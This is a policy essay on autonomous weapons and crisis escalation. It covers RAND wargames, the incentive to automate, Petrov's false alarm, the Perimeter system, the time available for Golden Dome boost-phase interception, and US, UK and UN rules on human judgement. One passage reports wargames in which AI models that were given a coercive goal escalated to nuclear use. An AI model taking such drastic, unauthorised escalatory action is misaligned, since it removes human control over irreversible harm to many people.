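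Wong said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines "escalated in ways that humans didn't expect and couldn't manage". RAND also lists the speed of autonomous systems as a cause of inadvertent escalation in the game. The sequence of moves supports Wong's claim better than the claim about speed. The blockade confused the Americans because they did not understand its purpose, and a slower pace would not have made it clearer. The first deaths came after Japan and the United States had concluded that China's behaviour was unacceptable, a human judgement that did not depend on machine speed.

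Players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to show resolve, much as a government might put troops on alert. This is risky because the enemy may not notice a change in software, while the ship that made the change becomes more likely to fire by accident. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at reading signals, especially signs that the enemy wants to de-escalate.

RAND fairly calls the work exploratory, since it was only one game. If the same scenario would have led to deaths half the time with people making all the decisions, one game with deaths is weak evidence that automation caused them. China also had different goals from its opponents and automated more of its decisions, so nobody can tell which difference mattered.

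There is some reason to suspect that the players' goals contributed to the escalation in RAND's wargame. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes small wargames in which AI models played two nuclear-armed states. The models avoided war when they set their own aims, even after one side received extra weapons. When the designers told that side to settle a border dispute on its own terms, it escalated to nuclear use. China began RAND's wargame from a similar position. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and varied neither speed nor human involvement, so their results are only a reason to run a better test.

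Two existing studies could be combined into a better test. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), 107 national security experts played a fictional US–China crisis. They could let an AI weapon fire automatically or only have it pick targets, and later had to deal with a misfire that caused casualties. But players who chose automatic fire may have been bolder to begin with, so differences in their later decisions could reflect the players rather than the firing mode. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes 2023 crisis games that avoided this problem through random assignment, but they varied what players knew about a rival's AI, not how fast their own weapons acted. A combined study could assign the firing mode at random and compare how many crises spread after the same misfire.

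### When automation calms a crisis

An automatic defence can give leaders time to decide how to respond to an attack. If a ship's guns destroy an incoming missile before anyone could have approved the shot, the crew survives and the government has time to find out who fired and why. If the missile hits, leaders have to decide how to respond while the navy is still establishing how many people died. Shooting down a missile also does not count as return fire in the formula above, because it gives the enemy's weapons nothing to react to. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation also considers air defences less escalatory than offensive weapons, apart from the risk that they hit an airliner.

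Automated warning can save time in the same way, but only if the warning is true. *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance* (Ariga, 2026) describes how news of a missile launch over the Korean Peninsula would pass through automated processing, the merging of data from several sensors, and a chain of networks before a person saw it. Each layer speeds up the warning but adds another place where an enemy could tamper with it.

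Destroying a machine may also provoke an opponent less than killing people. Wong's team had wondered whether anyone would care much if robots destroyed one another, and the mood of its game changed sharply when people first died. In research discussed in The Forge, an Australian military journal, Erik Lin-Greenberg found that wargame players retaliated less for a lost drone than for a lost crewed aircraft.

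However, uncrewed targets are also more tempting because attacking them is less provocative. China's players attacked an uncrewed cargo ship and uncrewed aircraft, which led to the sinking of the submarine. Suppose losing a drone is only a fifth as likely to start a war as losing a crewed aircraft, but governments shoot at drones ten times as often. The overall risk then doubles. Nobody has good estimates of either number, so it is hard to say whether uncrewed forces make war more or less likely.

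Keeping people in charge does not guarantee restraint either. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) gave the same crisis, a disabled American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait, to a committee of people and a committee played entirely by GPT-4, an AI model from 2023. The people escalated more. One crisis cannot show that this is typical, and GPT-4 was advising a government, not firing weapons in seconds. But the result is evidence against assuming that people always decide more calmly than AI.

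### The incentive to automate first

Two sides might each give up their human checkpoint even if a flash war would be a disaster for both. Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, explains why in *When Speed Kills* (2019). A government that fears defeat by a faster enemy has a reason to automate, even if it would prefer that nobody did.

The table gives invented scores for one side's outcome, where higher is better. If that side automates and the enemy does not, it gains some advantage in battle, but the added risk of accidents makes its outcome worse than if neither side had automated.

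| | Enemy keeps its checkpoint | Enemy automates |
|---|---|---|
| We keep ours | 10 | 0 |
| We automate | 8 | 4 |

With these numbers, a government should keep its checkpoint if it is sure the enemy will too, and automate if it thinks the enemy is more than one-third likely to automate. Both governments may prefer that both keep their checkpoints (top left) and still end up automating (bottom right). Inspections can't easily reassure them, because an enemy can change a weapon's firing mode with a software setting.

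Fear of a flash war favors keeping the checkpoint. If leaders expect mutual automation to be nearly as bad as defeat and score it 1 instead of 4, they should keep the checkpoint until the chance that the enemy automates reaches two in three. The choice also depends on how much worse it is to be the slower side. The table scores that outcome 0, which is too pessimistic when a person has enough time to decide.

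Feldman and colleagues expect militaries to keep automating unless a treaty prevents it. In their account, each success with automation would move the person further from the decision, first to supervising and finally to being a "killswitch operator". The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, expects more restraint in one important case, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. It thinks American leaders would limit autonomous weapons there because of the risk of escalation, and use them mainly to gather intelligence or as smart mines. Mines are an odd exception, since they attack without anyone approving the target. Still, a government that expects to be blamed for the first shot has a strong reason to keep control of it, and that reason is missing from arguments based only on speed.

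### Circuit breakers for armed forces

The easiest precaution is to keep uncrewed craft at a distance from the other side's forces. Breaking Defense (2024) reports on a tabletop game about uncrewed aircraft and vessels near China, run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, another American think tank. The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for such craft even if China refused them, or agreed and then cheated. This is sensible, because a rule that keeps American drones away from Chinese ships prevents some accidents whatever China does. But the rule cannot stop a Chinese drone from coming closer, and an enemy may use the gap to push American craft out of waters they want to patrol.

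A limit on return fire could stop an exchange from growing. In the formula, the product of the two sides' responses has to stay below 1, so one side can achieve this alone. If the enemy fires 1.5 shots for each one it receives and the restrained side fires 0.5, the product is 0.75. An exchange that starts with one stray enemy shot then ends after about four shots at the restrained side and two at the enemy, so the restrained side needs a defence that can stop or survive four shots. An enemy that means to attack will not respond to restraint, and during the first few shots an accident and an attack may look the same.

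Forced pauses cannot apply to self-defence, because even a subsonic missile can cross the full range of a Phalanx gun in the five seconds for which trading stopped in Chicago. A ship could instead automatically shoot down whatever approaches it, but wait ten minutes and require a person's approval before attacking the launcher. During the wait, the crew should compare the ship's tracks with those of other ships and look for a fault, since the late price reports of 2010 suggest that better information may have mattered as much as the pause. An enemy that knows about the rule has ten minutes to fire again from the same place. That risk is acceptable if the ship has enough interceptors to last, or if the launcher would be as easy to hit afterwards.

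A hotline is much slower, since two governments could hardly connect a call, find someone with authority and agree on what had happened within the minute that produced 387 shots. A call could still keep a clash between drones from becoming a missile attack an hour later, but only if the other government answers, tells the truth and can order its own weapons to stop. Jamming could block that order even when both leaders want to stop, unless the weapons stop by themselves when they lose contact.

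Governments can also use such channels before anything goes wrong. The John Quincy Adams Society (2025), an American foreign policy group, proposes confidence-building measures with China, including joint notification of missile launches. A navy that expects a missile test at noon is less likely to mistake it for an attack. But an enemy could announce a test to disguise a real attack, so the navy would still have to keep its defences on.

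## Nuclear launch and boost-phase interception

Hotlines and launch notices help only if the other government uses them honestly. Nuclear powers can also give their leaders more time without the enemy's cooperation, by building forces that can retaliate after an attack has landed. Such forces don't give more time to a defence that must hit a nuclear missile while its engine is burning, because the engine stops within minutes.

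### How long a leader has

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about 40 minutes to fly from North Korea to Boston, according to the American Physical Society's 2025 study *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense*. One from Russia takes roughly 30 minutes, and a missile from a submarine near the coast takes perhaps 10 to 15.

The leader gets only part of that time to decide. If staff need 8 minutes to detect the launch, check it and brief the leader, and crews need 7 minutes to authenticate an order and launch before the enemy's missiles arrive, a 30-minute flight leaves the leader 15 minutes and a 12-minute flight leaves none.

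But this deadline applies only to weapons that the attack would destroy. A country with 400 warheads in silos and 600 on submarines at sea would still have 640 if its leader waited and lost 90% of the silo warheads. The leader would have days or weeks to use those, and so could wait to see whether anything explodes. Supporters of launching under attack object that waiting sacrifices missiles that could have hit the enemy's remaining silos. That is a real military loss, but launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war.

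Waiting also requires that the submarines stay hidden and that someone with authority survives and can reach them. In case both the leadership and the communications link are lost, British prime ministers write letters of instruction, which submarine commanders open only if the government appears to have been destroyed. The prime minister thus authorises any launch in advance, but a person still carries it out.

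### Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when the Soviet satellite warning system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. The system rated the warning as highly reliable. David Hoffman, an American journalist who interviewed Petrov, tells the story in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Relations were already tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

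Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and had faults, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. No missiles arrived. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket engines.

Some invented numbers show why his doubt was reasonable. If the chance of a real attack on any given night was 1 in 10,000, and the chance of a false alarm from the new system was 1 in 100, an alarm was about 100 times more likely to be false than real. If one real attack in 50 began with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms looked that small, the odds of a false alarm rise to 2,500 to 1. In a crisis that raised the chance of attack to 1 in 100, they would be only 25 to 1.

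Petrov later said that he had never been certain. He could not launch anything himself; his job was to assess the warning and report it. His superiors might have waited for the radars whatever he said, so nobody knows whether a different report would have led to war. This is also a single case, and it is famous because it ended well. The captain of the Vincennes shot down an airliner even though he had nearly four minutes and a computer with the correct data.

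His reasoning could also have failed against a clever enemy. If American planners had known that Soviet officers would dismiss a small attack, they could have opened with a few missiles aimed at command posts. And a programmer could have written a rule to distrust small attacks if anyone had thought of it beforehand. The case supports the narrower claim that a person can catch a machine's error if they know something its designers left out and have time to use it.

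### Perimeter and the people in its bunker

The Soviet Union also built a system, Perimeter, to retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. It entered service in 1985. Most public knowledge of it comes from Bruce Blair, an American former missile officer who described it in 1993, and from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on it and later spoke to Hoffman. By their accounts, it works roughly like this:

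1. In a crisis, the high command switches the system on.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, shocks and radiation.
3. The system checks whether its links to the General Staff still work.
4. If it detects explosions and the links are dead, authority to launch passes to a small crew in a deep bunker.
5. The crew launches command rockets, which fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

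In the Soviet Perimeter system, people act twice, once in advance and once at the end. Hoffman reports that Soviet planners considered a version without the crew and rejected it. It is less clear how much the crew could decide. Cut off in a bunker, they would depend largely on the same sensors whose readings had just triggered their authority, and their training may have left little room for refusal. A Russian general said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, but outsiders cannot verify whether the present version still includes the final human step.

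Yarynich defended the system as a safeguard against haste. A leader with an ambiguous warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the warning proved true. But once the system is on, an accidental nuclear explosion combined with a communications failure could look like an attack that had killed the leadership. Enemy jamming or a broken cable could cause the communications failure.

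### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser called it the first such statement by the two countries, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point. The commitment, one sentence in a meeting summary, does not define human control or provide for inspections, and Russia is not a party to it.

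American law goes little further. The defence authorisation act for 2025 states a policy that AI should not weaken the principle of positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 act, finished on 10 June 2026, contains a stronger rule. It would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Members of both parties sought such a ban in 2023.

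By mid-November 2026 the ban was still not law. On 14 July the Senate failed, in a 50–46 vote, to start debate on its bill, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, explains that Democrats were objecting mainly to the war in Iran. The nuclear clause was not the obstacle. The House passed its own version on 22 July. According to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (17 November 2026), Congress still had to negotiate and pass a joint text and had very little time. If it does not finish before the new Congress meets in January, the bill lapses.

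Even if the ban passes, it will cover only the last step. The committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026). The ban's wording also doesn't cover AI used for warning and advice. A president could receive a machine's estimate that an attack is 97% certain, a machine's list of options and a five-minute countdown, then give the order personally. That would satisfy both the ban and the statement with Xi. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review was broader because it promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision.

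Automated warning could remove the clues that helped Petrov, who could see that the satellites reported missiles and the radars did not. If software merges both into a single score, operators will not see the disagreement unless someone designs the display to show it. The Space Review argues more generally that the Pentagon should specify what military decision software must be able to show about its reasoning.

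### The seconds before the engine stops

None of these nuclear promises covers the decision to fire an interceptor, which carries no nuclear warhead, though rules for conventional weapons may apply. Interceptors became more important on 27 January 2025, when President Trump ordered a new US missile defence, soon called Golden Dome. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) quotes the order's requirement for "proliferated space-based interceptors capable of boost-phase intercept".

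The boost phase is the part of the flight when the missile's engines burn, three to five minutes for current ICBMs. The exhaust is bright, and one hit can stop every warhead on board. Afterwards the warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes, possibly among decoys. But an interceptor has to reach the missile before it is going fast enough to throw its warhead at the target. The time left for a decision is therefore:

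> decision time = latest useful interception − time when a firing solution is ready − interceptor flight time

A firing solution is an estimate of the missile's path accurate enough to aim an interceptor. The American Physical Society calculated the times in the table, measured in seconds from launch, for two North Korean missiles, the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 and the faster-burning, solid-fuelled Hwasong-18. The table also gives the minimum number of orbiting interceptors needed in each case.

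| | Hwasong-15 | Hwasong-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Engine burns for | 289 s | about 170 s |
| Sensors detect the launch | 45 s | 30 s |
| Firing solution ready | 65 s | 45 s |
| Latest useful interception | 285 s | 165 s |
| Left for decision and flight | 220 s | 120 s |
| Interceptors for one missile, no decision time | 400 | 1,600 |
| Same, with 30 s to decide | 500 | 3,600 |
| Interceptors for ten missiles, no decision time | 4,000 | 16,000 |
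| Same, with 30 s to decide | 5,500 | 36,000 |

These figures are for a defense that does not cover Alaska or the northern parts of the mainland. Protecting northern cities reduces the time available by another 10 seconds. Protecting Alaska reduces it by 25 seconds against the Hwasong-15 and 20 seconds against the Hwasong-18.

So many interceptors are necessary because they orbit the Earth constantly, and only a few are near the launch site at any moment. Todd Harrison, an analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, gives this explanation in Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors*. If a person takes longer to decide, the interceptor has less time to fly and must start closer, so the defender needs a denser constellation. Each interceptor covers a circle whose radius grows with its flight time, which gives a rough rule:

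> number of interceptors ∝ 1 ÷ (flight time)²

Cutting the flight time from 120 to 90 seconds increases the number by 78% under this rule. The study's increase for the Hwasong-18 is larger, 125%, partly because an interceptor spends about its first 40 seconds accelerating.

### What 30 seconds costs

The study assumes that each interceptor and its orbiting housing together weigh about 600 kg, and that building and launching them costs $32 million to $54 million per tonne. At those prices, the 2,000 extra interceptors that allow 30 seconds against one Hwasong-18 would cost roughly $38 billion to $65 billion. Allowing the same 30 seconds against ten would cost about $380 billion to $650 billion. Cheaper commercial rockets and satellites could reduce these costs by a factor of ten or more, though according to the study a defence programme would probably not get the full saving. An enemy can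 add another missile for about $20 million.

Spending more may not make time for a human decision if the interceptors are on ships or drones. They would have to wait off North Korea's coast, beyond the range of its air defences, and a 30-second delay would shorten their reach against the Hwasong-18 by about 135 km. The study finds that this would leave them no usable position.

The person may not get the 30 seconds, because the study's "decision time" covers any extra time after the first estimate of the missile's path, including time to work out whether the object is an ICBM, another rocket or a trick. Frederick Lamb, who chaired the study, estimates in *The "Golden Dome"* (Lamb, 2026) that a defence would usually need 30 seconds or more for this identification alone. If a person then took 10 seconds, the flight time against a Hwasong-18 would fall from 90 to 80 seconds. By the rough rule,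 that would add more than 900 interceptors to the 3,600.

A missile launched from Russia would leave even less time. Lamb calculates that one from the nearest Russian base could reach Seattle after boosting for only 150 seconds, and an enemy could shorten the boost further. If the defence needs 45 seconds before it can fire and 30 more for identification, 75 seconds remain for the interceptor's flight and any human approval.

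Firing interceptors without human approval is worrying partly because a mistake could do harm. China launches dozens of rockets into space every year, and no country has ever launched a nuclear ICBM attack, so nearly every peacetime alarm would have a cause other than an attack. A mistaken shot could destroy a satellite launcher over foreign territory. Even hitting a real missile might leave a live warhead to fall short and explode in China, Russia or Canada. But a warhead that got through could kill a million people, so a commander who believed an attack had begun would have good reason to fire without waiting for approval.

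An enemy could also launch cheap decoy rockets to draw automatic fire and use up the interceptors overhead, much as decoys can empty a launcher on the ground. The study estimates that orbital motion takes about 200 seconds to refill a gap in the constellation, so real missiles launched within that time might meet too few interceptors.

### Golden Dome's adjustable automation

Officials have not said that a person will approve every Golden Dome interception. At an August 2025 industry symposium, they gave no details of what AI-enabled fire control would mean (Defense One, 2025). But Dan Wald of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton described "moving the human from 'in the loop' to 'on the loop'" at the same event. His company has since won a contract for interceptor prototypes.

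General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, went further a year later. Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* quotes him as wanting operators to choose how much automation to use, "from none to fully automated". He expected them to choose more as a fight became too fast for humans.

That is hard to reconcile with a Pentagon official's assurance, in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Both statements could be true if choosing the automatic setting counts as the human decision, or if the Pentagon does not count an interception as critical. The automatic setting would authorise interceptions in advance, so its safety would depend on limits that officials have not published, such as which launch sites it covers, how it treats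 announced space launches and when it switches off.

They still have time to set them. In August 2026 the interceptor competition had completed only the first of its four tests, and Guetlein said the Pentagon would decide on production after all four.

The limits could differ by phase of flight. Waiting thirty seconds for human approval would use a quarter of the time available against a Hwasong-18 during boost, but only 2.5% of a 20-minute coast through space. Requiring approval for the later shots would therefore delay the defence little, while requiring it during boost could make the defence useless or enormously expensive. For retaliation, governments have already bought submarines that allow them to wait, and they would not need a larger fleet to take a few more minutes to decide.

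The two decisions also affect each other. At the Reagan Foundation's *Defending the Homeland* panel, a speaker told Guetlein that his job was to give the president more time and options. An interceptor that destroyed a lone missile without approval could do that, since the president would not have to decide whether to retaliate while a warhead was heading for a city. But the American Physical Society warns that interceptors meant for North Korea would also threaten China's missiles. If Chinese leaders doubted that enough of their weapons would survive both an American strike and the interceptors, they would have more reason to launch on a warning, with only minutes to check it. They could avoid that by building more missiles, but the United States would then need more interceptors.

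## American, British and UN rules on human judgement

When the Pentagon sets limits for Golden Dome's automatic setting, it can build on Directive 3000.09, its policy since 2012 on weapons that choose their own targets. The most recent public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. The directive prohibits neither the development nor the use of autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, though news reports sometimes describe it as a ban. Because the directive is an internal policy, the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

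### What "appropriate" judgement requires

The directive's central rule requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person need not approve each shot. A 2018 US government paper, quoted in a Congressional Research Service briefing, calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of judgement differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The briefing adds that human judgement need not mean manual control and can consist of broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A captain exercises this kind of judgement when switching a Phalanx gun to automatic in an empty ocean.

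A standard with no fixed minimum is hard to violate, but other clauses are more specific. Trained operators must be able to understand the display and see what the system is doing. The services must certify that operators know the weapon's capabilities. Testers must check that the weapon works against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". If the expected countermeasures change substantially, an autonomous weapon that needed senior approval may need it again. The Patriot crews of 2003 would not have met the training rule, because the Army had not taught them about classification errors that its own tests had found.

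The directive's categories depend on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, and it can use terminal guidance as long as the operator still makes that selection. A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. A soldier who selects three tanks on a screen is using a semi-autonomous weapon, while one who sends a drone to attack any tank of a certain model in a valley is using an autonomous one.

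Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article on an American legal website, describes a case that the definition does not settle. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one.

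At 30 km/h, a tank can travel 10 km in 20 minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere in an area of about 314 km². That area may contain other tanks, including friendly ones, that nobody had seen when the commander approved the attack. If searching this area still counts as attacking the original group, almost any search for tanks could be classed as semi-autonomous. The Pentagon could prevent this by requiring the software to track each selected tank continuously until impact.

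### What the directive requires when the link fails

The clause that matters most under jamming requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time, an area and other limits that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input". A jammed weapon cannot obtain input, so it must stop if it is about to exceed those limits. The clause does not mention communications, so it lets a weapon that is still within the limits continue without a link.

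The directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of "failure" and requires designers to minimise the consequences. It specifies that this does not mean reducing risk as far as possible by never attacking. Designers and commanders therefore still have to choose what each weapon does if it loses communications.

If an American drone locks on to a truck that its pilot has selected, loses the link and hits the truck, it has behaved as a semi-autonomous weapon should. If it loses track of the truck and chooses another one by itself, it has behaved as an autonomous weapon, and a drone designed to do this normally needs approval from senior officials. A field commander can't avoid this requirement by changing a setting, because the directive also forbids any use or modification that needs senior approval but doesn't have it.

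That prohibition matters because some drones can do more than their users allow. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets and could apparently carry out a whole mission alone. In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said an operator still made the final decision to attack. A unit that is losing most of its drones to jamming would have a strong reason to remove that step. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but a law passed for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

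The directive excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, and gives wire-guided ones as an example. This probably also excludes a fibre-optic drone if the pilot flies it all the way to the target. The exclusion makes sense because the pilot can still call off the attack. The directive also excludes mines, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to them, because a mine can attack weeks after anyone last checked what was nearby. Separate rules do cover mines.

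### Defences that skip the senior review

An autonomous weapon needs approval from two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and again before the forces receive it. Certain supervised defences are exempt from this review. They may select and attack objects, but not people, to protect a crewed vehicle, a ship or a staffed base against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which come too fast or in too great a number for the operator to handle.

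The exemption covers only the senior review. The weapon still needs testing, a legal review, trained operators and a design that allows appropriate human judgement. It also needs a supervisor who can stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which is difficult in the attacks the exemption covers. A missile at 900 metres per second crosses a Phalanx gun's range in less than two seconds, so the supervisor cannot prevent the first burst. They might stop the gun before it fires at something else, which may be soon enough if the first target was a drone but is too late if it was a friendly helicopter.

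The senior reviewers check, among other things, whether the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to non-targets, but an exempt defence doesn't go through that check. Patriot would probably be exempt when it protects a base, because it attacks aircraft and missiles under an operator's supervision. Yet its two shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 are among the best-documented examples of what such a review should look for. The Pentagon could keep the exemption for ships in open water and require a review wherever friendly or civilian aircraft regularly fly.

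The exemption also covers launchers located away from the base they protect. An enemy can jam the link between such a launcher and its supervisor, so that nobody can stop the weapon. The directive does not state whether a launcher that has lost its link must hold fire. The exemption would be even harder to apply to Golden Dome's boost-phase interceptors, since destroying a missile above North Korea does not seem like "local defense". If the exemption does not cover them, their automatic setting should go through senior review, and there is still time for that.

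Directive 3000.09 does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities. This exclusion covers both a program that isolates an infected office computer and one that attacks a foreign hospital's network because an enemy forged the source of an intrusion. Other laws and policies may restrict the second program, but the directive does not require a human checkpoint for it. The directive does set cybersecurity requirements for the weapons it covers, so their designers must protect the operator's controls against intrusion.

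### The American changes of 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, but did not publish, a new edition of its targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to attack. Bloomberg reviewed a copy, and NDTV carried its report in June. A new chapter describes a future move from systems in which a person initiates each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and enemies' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

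The passage comes close to officially stating the argument from speed, though the word "may" leaves its conclusion open. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the changes came from a multi-year process that drew on exercises and wargames. The wargames are weaker support for the changes if they assumed that speed wins, as some wargames have.

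The Pentagon replied to Bloomberg that it keeps a human in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This does not directly contradict the doctrine, because the reply is about the present and the doctrine describes a possible future. But a Phalanx gun in automatic mode selects and shoots at its own targets, so the reply is accurate only if the Pentagon does not count the gun's older, rule-based software as AI.

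President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, or until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Annual reviews could help the rules keep up with new countermeasures, but they could also gradually weaken the rules through changes too small to attract much attention.

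Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and Marine combat veteran, objected in a letter to Hegseth on 12 June. He doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse how the changes might endanger American troops, and asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. He also worried that an enemy might deliberately trick an American weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, which might then close its bases or airspace to American forces.

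Gallego gave no evidence that any enemy has such a plan, and he asked whether the Pentagon had looked into it. The method is plausible, though, because decoys and forged signals can make software attack the wrong object, and a single well-placed mistake would be enough. A short deadline for rewriting the policy does not by itself shorten the testing of any weapon, so how much the risk grows depends on what the new text allows.

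The Pentagon does not appear to have published the new directive. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a *Washington Post* report, listed it as unreleased in late September, and there was no public sign of it by early December. It may still exist, since the Pentagon also withheld its new targeting doctrine from the public. By law, the Secretary of Defense must tell the defence committees in Congress about any change to the directive within 30 days, so some legislators may see it before the public does.

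Meanwhile the Pentagon is preparing to use many more autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new headquarters for drones and other uncrewed forces is due to begin work by 1 October 2027. But the office that helps staff apply the Pentagon's AI guidelines is understaffed. As of February, it had filled three of its ten authorised positions, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), which describes an October review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.

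The auditors also surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small, not all of the projects are weapons, and some were at an early stage. Even so, monitoring after deployment is how the Pentagon would find out that an enemy had learned to fool one of these systems.

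### The Senate's attempt to define judgement

The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to make the standard more precise. Its draft defence bill, finished in June, would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the senior review into law. According to the Arms Control Association, weapons would have to allow supervision by an operator, include a way to intervene or terminate, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. They would also have to give controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of how they selected targets. A central record would track failures and near misses. (The same bill contains the ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons.)

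Records and reports of near misses would be useful even if an enemy jammed the link. A shared record of Patriot's errors in tests might have taught its crew to doubt what the screen showed, though a ban on keeping such incidents in separate files would not have saved the Tornado. The requirements for intervention and manual control are more ambiguous. If a weapon only has to have these features, a drone complies with the law even when jamming makes them useless. If they have to work throughout the attack, the drone must stop whenever it loses its link, and an enemy can disable it with a jammer.

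The committee also wants the Pentagon's independent testing office to test whether weapons work against adaptive enemies. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which would make the testing much less thorough. The House version of the bill covers many of the same issues but leaves more details to the Pentagon.

Congress seems to have still been working on the bill in early December. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes doubts about whether Congress would support the new autonomous warfare headquarters. If the Senate's rules are dropped, their supporters may get another chance. *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that Jack Reed, who co-wrote the text the rules are based on, is in line to chair the Senate committee from January 2027.

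### Britain and the enemy who does not care

British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that people always choose targets. One official told the *Financial Times* that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", Semafor reports. Other NATO countries are debating similar changes.

The official may well be right about the adversaries, but that alone does not show that British forces need to follow them. The enemy's lack of a checkpoint matters when both sides are racing to fire first, as in the example of two fighters that detect each other within missile range. It matters much less to a gun crew protecting a supply depot from slow drones, because the crew has the same time to respond whether a person or a program chose the depot as the target.

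The remark also does not address whether the machine will choose correctly. An enemy that does not mind hitting the wrong people can accept a less accurate weapon than Britain can. Britain must obey the laws that protect civilians even if its enemy does not, so it cannot simply copy the enemy's settings.

Jamming is a better reason to change the rule, because it can stop a British order from reaching a drone no matter how much time there is to send it. That would justify letting the drone finish an attack on a target a person has already chosen, which a rule requiring human target choice could still allow. To justify letting the drone find its own target, the officials would have to show that cables, relays and terminal guidance cannot overcome the jamming.

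### What states agreed in Geneva

The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Decisions require consensus, so any member can block one. At the expert group's September 2026 meeting, the United States and Russia forced negotiators to delete a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS. As that meeting was ending, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that diplomats doubted there would be an agreement.

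The treaty's members then held a five-day review conference in Geneva, which ended early on 21 November. They gave the expert group two years to produce an "instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. The agreed wording was that the group would "elaborate" the instrument, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. Some delegations had refused to accept "negotiate", according to the conference president's remarks in Yeni Şafak.

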